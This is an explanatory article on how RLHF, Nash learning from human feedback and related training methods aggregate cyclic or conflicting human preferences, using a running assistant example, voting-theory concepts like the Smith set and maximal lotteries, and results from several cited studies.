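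Supporters of Borda's method value it for finding compromises that no group strongly opposes, while critics complain that it rewards bland responses. Here it does not find such a compromise, because it chooses *a*, which the third group ranks last.

The second stage of training turns a small lead into a large one. Developers usually penalize the language model for moving away from a *reference model*, typically the model as it was before this stage. In theory, the trained model produces each response with probability proportional to its probability under the reference model times e^(βs), where s is the response's score and β is larger when the penalty is weaker. If the reference model is equally likely to choose each of the five options, the trained model chooses option *a* about 83 percent of the time when β = 10 and about 99 percent of the time when β = 20.

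The result also depends on which responses the developers sample for comparison. Suppose 60 percent of the sampled responses are verdicts and each of the other four options makes up 10 percent. If a comparison between identical responses counts as a tie, a's Borda score is now 45 percent, while b and c have 58 percent because they beat the verdict. The reward model then favours asking a question or declining, although nobody's preferences have changed.

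### Taking a majority vote first

If developers reduce the judgments on each pair to a majority vote before fitting the scores, the reward model ranks responses by Copeland's rule, by the same argument. For the assistant, response a still comes first, but its lead over b, c and d grows from 0.27 to 0.91 because every two-thirds majority now counts as unanimous. The model predicts that 71 percent prefer the survey to the verdict, which is further from the true share than its earlier prediction.

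Majority labels do have an advantage when there is a Condorcet winner. Copeland's rule always chooses it, while Borda's method may not.

All these results assume that the reward model can give each response any score. A real reward model computes scores from features of the text, so changing one response's score also changes others. Halpern and colleagues describe a theorem by Ge and colleagues about linear reward models, which score a response by taking a weighted sum of its features, with the same weights for every response. Even if everyone prefers x to y, the best-fitting weights can give y the higher score, because getting this comparison wrong may allow a better fit to the others.

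### Training a model against a rival

*Nash learning from human feedback* (NLHF), which Munos and colleagues proposed in 2023, replaces the single score with a preference model that takes two responses and predicts the share of people who prefer the first. Two language models then play a game in which they answer the same prompt, and each model's payoff is the share of people who prefer its response. Developers train the model toward the game's equilibrium, where it does as well as possible against its strongest opponent. In practice, they approach the equilibrium through self-play, in which the model being trained also generates the opponent's responses.

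If there is no reference-model penalty and the list of responses is finite, an equilibrium strategy is a maximal lottery. The payoff is one half plus half the majority margin, measured as a share of the public, so the game has the same optimal strategies as one whose payoff is the margin itself. The assistant's equilibrium strategy is to choose a, b and d with probability one third each.

The equilibrium is a maximal lottery only if half of the people who like two responses equally count for each one. Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues (2025) point out in *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* that this happens automatically if such people pick at random. It does not happen if they tend to pick the response they see first, so developers should randomize the order in which responses appear.

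Maura-Rivero and colleagues also tested the theory on Gemma 2 2B, a small language model from Google. They asked it to choose a favourite colour from red, blue and green and trained it on 2,048 artificial comparisons. For each comparison, a program drew two colours and one member of an invented population, and recorded which colour that person preferred. They trained one copy of the model with standard RLHF and another with a self-play method that approximates a maximal lottery.

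| Population | RLHF result | Self-play result |
|---|---|---|
| 40% rank red, green, blue; 60% rank blue, red, green | Red almost always | Blue almost always |
| The same people without green | Blue almost always | Blue almost always |
| Three equal groups with cyclic preferences | One colour always (green in the reported run) | Each colour about 33% |

In the first population, 60 percent of people like blue best, but RLHF selects red, which has a higher Borda score because nobody ranks it last. Removing green, which nobody likes best, changes the selection to blue. In the third population, all three colours have equal Borda scores, so RLHF's selection depends on chance details of training.

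In the experiment, both methods behaved as the theory predicts for one prompt with three possible answers. Open-ended questions are a much harder test. The choice of green was also arbitrary only because the cycle was perfectly symmetric. In the assistant example, by contrast, RLHF would choose a because a beats c and e.

### Which payoffs keep a model inside the Smith set?

The payoff in this game need not be the share of people who prefer a response. Shi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Fundamental Limits of Game-Theoretic LLM Alignment*, allowed any function of that share and worked out which functions give acceptable results when no two responses tie. They proved two main results:

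- The model always gives the Condorcet winner, when there is one, exactly when every losing share pays less than a tie and every winning share pays at least as much as a tie.
- The model always stays inside the Smith set exactly when, in addition, each win gains as much relative to a tie as the corresponding loss costs. This result assumes that the payoff does not jump at one half.

If losses are penalized more than wins are rewarded, a model's equilibrium strategy can be to always give a response that loses to every other. Suppose, as an invented example, that three responses form a cycle with majorities of 75 percent, and each beats a fourth response by 51 to 49. A tie scores 0, a win with 75 percent scores 1, a loss to a 75 percent majority scores −3, and a loss with 49 percent scores −0.1. If the opponent mixes the first three responses evenly, a model that gives any of them averages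 −2/3. The fourth response never scores below −0.1, so the model always gives it at equilibrium.

The opposite error also takes the model outside the Smith set. Suppose each of three responses in one cycle narrowly beats each of three in another. If a large win raises the model's score more than a large loss lowers it, the model can do better on average against an opponent in its own cycle than against one in the other. The model's best strategy is then to match the opponent's cycle, while the opponent's is to avoid a match. The equilibrium therefore includes both cycles, although the second lies outside the Smith set.

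The ordinary NLHF payoff and the log-odds payoff, log(t/(1 − t)) for a share t, meet both conditions. If the public's preferences fit a Bradley–Terry model exactly, the log-odds game gives the same result as RLHF. Otherwise, it still keeps the model inside the Smith set. A payoff that counts only wins and losses also works, although it jumps at t = 1/2.

A learned preference model can break the second condition. Its predictions for x against y and for y against x should add up to 100 percent, but Shi and colleagues note that several models in use do not guarantee this. If the predictions do add up, every tie is predicted as 50 percent and every majority has the right direction, the language model stays inside the Smith set no matter how inaccurate the predicted sizes of the majorities are.

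However, staying inside the Smith set rules out nothing for the assistant, because its Smith set contains all five options. With the unequal groups of 25, 40 and 35 percent, the equilibrium gives some probability to e, although a covers it. Developers who want to rule out covered options have to do so separately or use a payoff that counts only wins, not their margins. The equilibrium mixture under that payoff defines the bipartisan set.

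Shi and colleagues also asked whether a game could make a model match a target distribution. If 51 percent of people prefer x to y, for example, one might want the model to give x 51 percent of the time. NLHF gives x every time. A different payoff cannot solve the problem in general if it meets three practical requirements:

- Identical responses always receive the same fixed payoff.
- The payoff for two different responses depends smoothly on the ratio of their target probabilities.
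- The formula does not depend on how many responses are possible.

No payoff of this kind can make the target the only equilibrium for every possible target. Dropping the third requirement makes matching possible. With n possible responses, the payoff can be minus the target probability of the opponent's response divided by that of one's own, plus n when the two responses are the same. A model that follows the target then has an average payoff of exactly zero against every response. But developers could not use this formula, because a language model has an enormous and unknown number of possible responses. The impossibility concerns games and does not cover every training method, since a modified form of RLHF can match the target when preferences fit a Bradley–Terry model.

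### How much welfare can be lost?

Comparisons show which response people prefer but say little about how much they benefit from it. Halpern and colleagues present limits on the resulting loss, which Gölz and colleagues proved under these assumptions:

- Each person's benefit from each response lies between 0 and 1.
- Each person compares responses according to a Bradley–Terry model, with the difference in benefit multiplied by a number η that is the same for everyone.
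- The method sees only anonymous pairwise results.

With η = 10, a person who values one response 0.1 more than another chooses it about 73 percent of the time. People can value the responses differently, so their combined preferences may still form a cycle.

*Distortion* here means the worst-case ratio of the best response's total benefit to the expected benefit of the method's choice. For large η, NLHF's distortion is at most about η/2, and no method can do better if each person contributes one comparison. Choosing the response with the highest Bradley–Terry score has a distortion of at least about η, and the best known upper limit grows as η². These limits rise with η because people who nearly always choose the better response reveal little about how much better it is.

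With the reference-model penalty, the NLHF guarantee still holds in a weaker form. It covers the trained model only against models that are no further from the reference than it is, so it doesn't show how much benefit is lost by staying close to a poor starting point.

These limits are a reason to prefer NLHF to a Bradley–Terry score when people's benefits are comparable and η is large, but we cannot infer from them which method does better on a typical prompt. It is also doubtful that everyone's benefits lie on the same scale for a question such as assisted dying, where some people may care far more than others about what the assistant says.

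### Repeated training can chase a cycle

Developers often train a model in rounds, collecting new comparisons between responses from the latest version. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2026) uses *identity preference optimization* (IPO) as its main example. IPO needs no reward model, but it raises the probability of each response according to its average chance of beating the sampled responses, so it is another form of Borda's method, with scores that depend on the sample.

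If the samples come from the latest model, those scores change every round. Suppose only a, b and d are available and the model currently favours a, the survey of positions. Many sampled responses are then surveys, so the verdict (d) scores well and the next model shifts towards it. Once verdicts are common, asking a question (b) scores well, and once questions are common, the survey scores well again.

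Chen and colleagues found when this movement dies out. Three settings matter:

- β is the strength of each update.
- λ is the share of sampling that comes from the latest model, with the rest coming from a fixed source.
- α is how closely the reference model follows the latest model, from 0 for a fixed reference to 1 for one that is replaced every round.

In an even three-way cycle where each win has a share of ½ + m, the model keeps oscillating if α² + m²β²λ²/3 is greater than 1. Near the even mixture, each round moves the model around the cycle and multiplies its distance from that mixture by roughly the square root of this sum. For majorities of two thirds, m is 1/6. With a fixed reference (α = 0), the oscillation then persists if βλ exceeds about 10.4. The threshold falls to about 4.5 with α = 0.9, and with α = 1 any positive βλ is enough. Developers can therefore stabilize training by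 making gentler updates, mixing in responses from a fixed source or keeping an older reference model.

Chen and colleagues also simulated this process for 3,000 rounds on each of 118 cyclic preference patterns, applying the update formula to menus of four responses without training any language models. Oscillation tended to increase with α and with βλ. The even mixture remains a fixed point even when training moves away from it, so oscillation does not rule out a mixed equilibrium.

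### Removing the majorities that contradict one another

Another approach keeps the single score but deletes enough majority results to break every cycle. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (Nasipuri, Chowdhury and Roy, 2026) describes a procedure that first orders responses by how many majority comparisons they lose, from fewest to most. It then discards every majority result that contradicts this order and fits a linear reward to the rest. The procedure never discards a unanimous preference, because a response that everyone prefers to another loses fewer comparisons.

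The fitting step temporarily gives each response its own adjustment so the scores can satisfy all the remaining comparisons. It sets the feature weights to keep both the adjustments and the remaining errors small. Developers would use only the weights, because they can't know the adjustment for a response nobody has seen.

Nasipuri and colleagues tested this on rankings from the Habermas machine experiments, in which groups of five people each ranked four AI-written statements. Each trial combined 500 of these group votes, covering 2,000 statements in total, and represented each statement as a list of 768 numbers.

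| Share of retained comparisons that the reward reversed | New method | Linear Bradley–Terry |
|---|---|---|
| All | 1.39% | 17.51% |
| Unanimous | 0.44% | 2.24% |
| Other majorities | 1.72% | 22.71% |

The improvement is large, but the test used the same comparisons as the fitting, so it measures how well a linear reward can reproduce known majorities, not how well it predicts people's views of new statements. The test also does not count the discarded results as errors.

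That omission matters most when preferences cycle. In the assistant's case, *a* has the fewest losses, so the procedure puts it first and deletes *d*'s win over *a*. The reward can then match every remaining comparison while ignoring the two thirds of the public who prefer a verdict to a survey. Deleting a result means choosing whose preference to override, so developers who use this method should publish the results it removes.

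The linear form also limits tournament solutions. Nasipuri and colleagues cite a proof that no rule using only the majority results can guarantee respect for unanimous preferences if its output must come from a linear reward. For example, the uncovered set excludes every Pareto-dominated option, but a linear reward trained to imitate it may not.

### Too few comparisons, and a stubborn starting point

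Every method described so far needs good estimates of what the public prefers, but a language model can produce far more responses than people can compare. Halpern and colleagues point out that training has to generalize to new responses, new prompts and people who never took part.

A few judgments can badly misrepresent a tournament. The assistant's five options form ten pairs, and each majority is two thirds. If one randomly chosen person judges each pair, the chance that all ten results match the majorities is (2/3)¹⁰, or less than 2 percent. With 101 people for each pair, it is above 99 percent. Collecting this many judgments may be practical for a few important policies, but not for every prompt. For ordinary prompts, the majorities come from a preference model's predictions, and a cycle in those predictions may be a mistake.

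Asking each person for more than one comparison also helps. If each person compares only one pair, the data can look the same whether everyone is indifferent or people are split between strong opposing views. Two comparisons per person can distinguish these cases in some models of preference.

The pull toward the reference model creates a different problem. Suppose the assistant starts out declining (c) 90 percent of the time and giving each other response 2.5 percent of the time. With β = 10, a penalty weight of 0.1, training on the fitted Bradley–Terry scores leaves it declining about 68 percent of the time. NLHF with the same penalty weight leaves it declining about 77 percent of the time, although without the penalty it would never decline.

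The penalty helps keep the model from exploiting errors in the learned preferences. But the penalized equilibrium may be closer to the starting point than to a maximal lottery, so a developer who says a model follows one should check what the model does.

### Cycles among people, criteria and models

Chen and colleagues' 118 patterns come from a dataset in which responses have separate ratings for several qualities. For each pair of responses, a program picked one quality at random and set the preference by the ratings for that quality. If x is more helpful than y, y is more accurate than z, and z is clearer than x, this can produce a cycle even when everyone agrees on every rating. The patterns therefore do not measure how often people's preferences cycle, although Chen and colleagues describe cyclic preferences as common in practice.

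Developers can address a cycle of this kind by deciding how much helpfulness, accuracy and clarity should count, and then applying the same standard to every pair. A cycle among people needs a different remedy. The assistant's three groups already have consistent rankings, so a clearer standard would not remove their disagreement.

Votes on AI models come closer to measuring public preferences, although the voters judge different prompts. In the combined LMArena votes that Khalaf and colleagues studied, the maximal lottery chose a single model. This happens only when no other model beats the chosen one, so those votes contained no cycle at the top. The result comes from ranking products and may not apply to questions where people disagree about values.

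Combining the votes hid disagreement between groups. Khalaf and colleagues grouped users by the language of their prompts. For the five most disputed pairs of models, two randomly drawn language groups preferred opposite models 42 to 47 percent of the time. On votes held back for testing, the robust lottery helped the worst-off groups and modestly hurt the best-off. It had a similar effect on HUMAINE, a second set of votes, with users grouped by ethnicity. Developers should therefore check whether groups prefer opposite models even when the combined votes have a clear winner.

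Directly measuring cycles among people requires the same people to rank the same responses. The Habermas machine data meet this requirement, but each group has only five people, so a cycle in one group is weak evidence about a whole public.

### When a minority's favourite gets no chance

NLHF never chooses c (declining), the third group's favourite, but gives a third of the probability to b, which nobody ranks first. Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond RLHF and NLHF*, object to this kind of result. With only two responses, they point out, both RLHF and NLHF always give the one most people prefer, even if the majority is slight, so a tiny shift in opinion can completely reverse the outcome.

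The proposed condition of *population-proportional alignment* requires each response's probability to be at least some positive fraction of the share of people who rank it first. A second condition limits how probable a group can make its favourite response by misreporting its preferences, and the limit depends on the group's size. RLHF and NLHF without a penalty fail both conditions, however small the required fraction or loose the limit.

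Picking a random person and giving that person's favourite response would meet both conditions. The assistant would then survey the positions, give a verdict or decline, each with probability one third. But pairwise results do not always reveal people's favourites. If half of a group ranks x, y, z and the other half ranks z, y, x, every pair ties. Every pair also ties in a second group where half rank y, x, z and the other half rank z, x, y. Half of the second group likes y best, while nobody in the first group does.

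Kim and colleagues therefore work out which sets of first-choice shares are consistent with the comparisons and choose a distribution close to them. For example, a response's share of first choices cannot exceed its support in its worst comparison. For the assistant, this limit is one third for every option, including b and e, which nobody ranks first. Protecting the third group's favourite may mean giving some probability to options that are nobody's favourite. Asking people for their first choice would avoid this.

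Another drawback of proportionality is that a fully proportional model overrules a 51 percent majority almost half the time. Kim and colleagues offer an adjustable version that can move towards always choosing the Condorcet winner, so developers still have to decide how much weight to give each aim. The condition also depends only on first choices, so it is unaffected by the third group ranking the survey last.

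Developers can also fit several reward models instead of forcing everyone's preferences into one score. Halpern and colleagues describe a method for finding a small set of models whose combined choices match the observed percentages. Three models, one for each group's ranking, would reproduce the assistant's data exactly, including the cycle, although each model is consistent on its own.

Given this set, the developers could have the assistant show several responses side by side, use the reward model that matches a user's stated preferences, or draw one of the three at random. Matching each user gives all three groups their favourite response, but it may narrow what people read and reinforce what they already think. Showing several responses avoids that problem when users can compare them, but it does not help when the assistant must take a single action.
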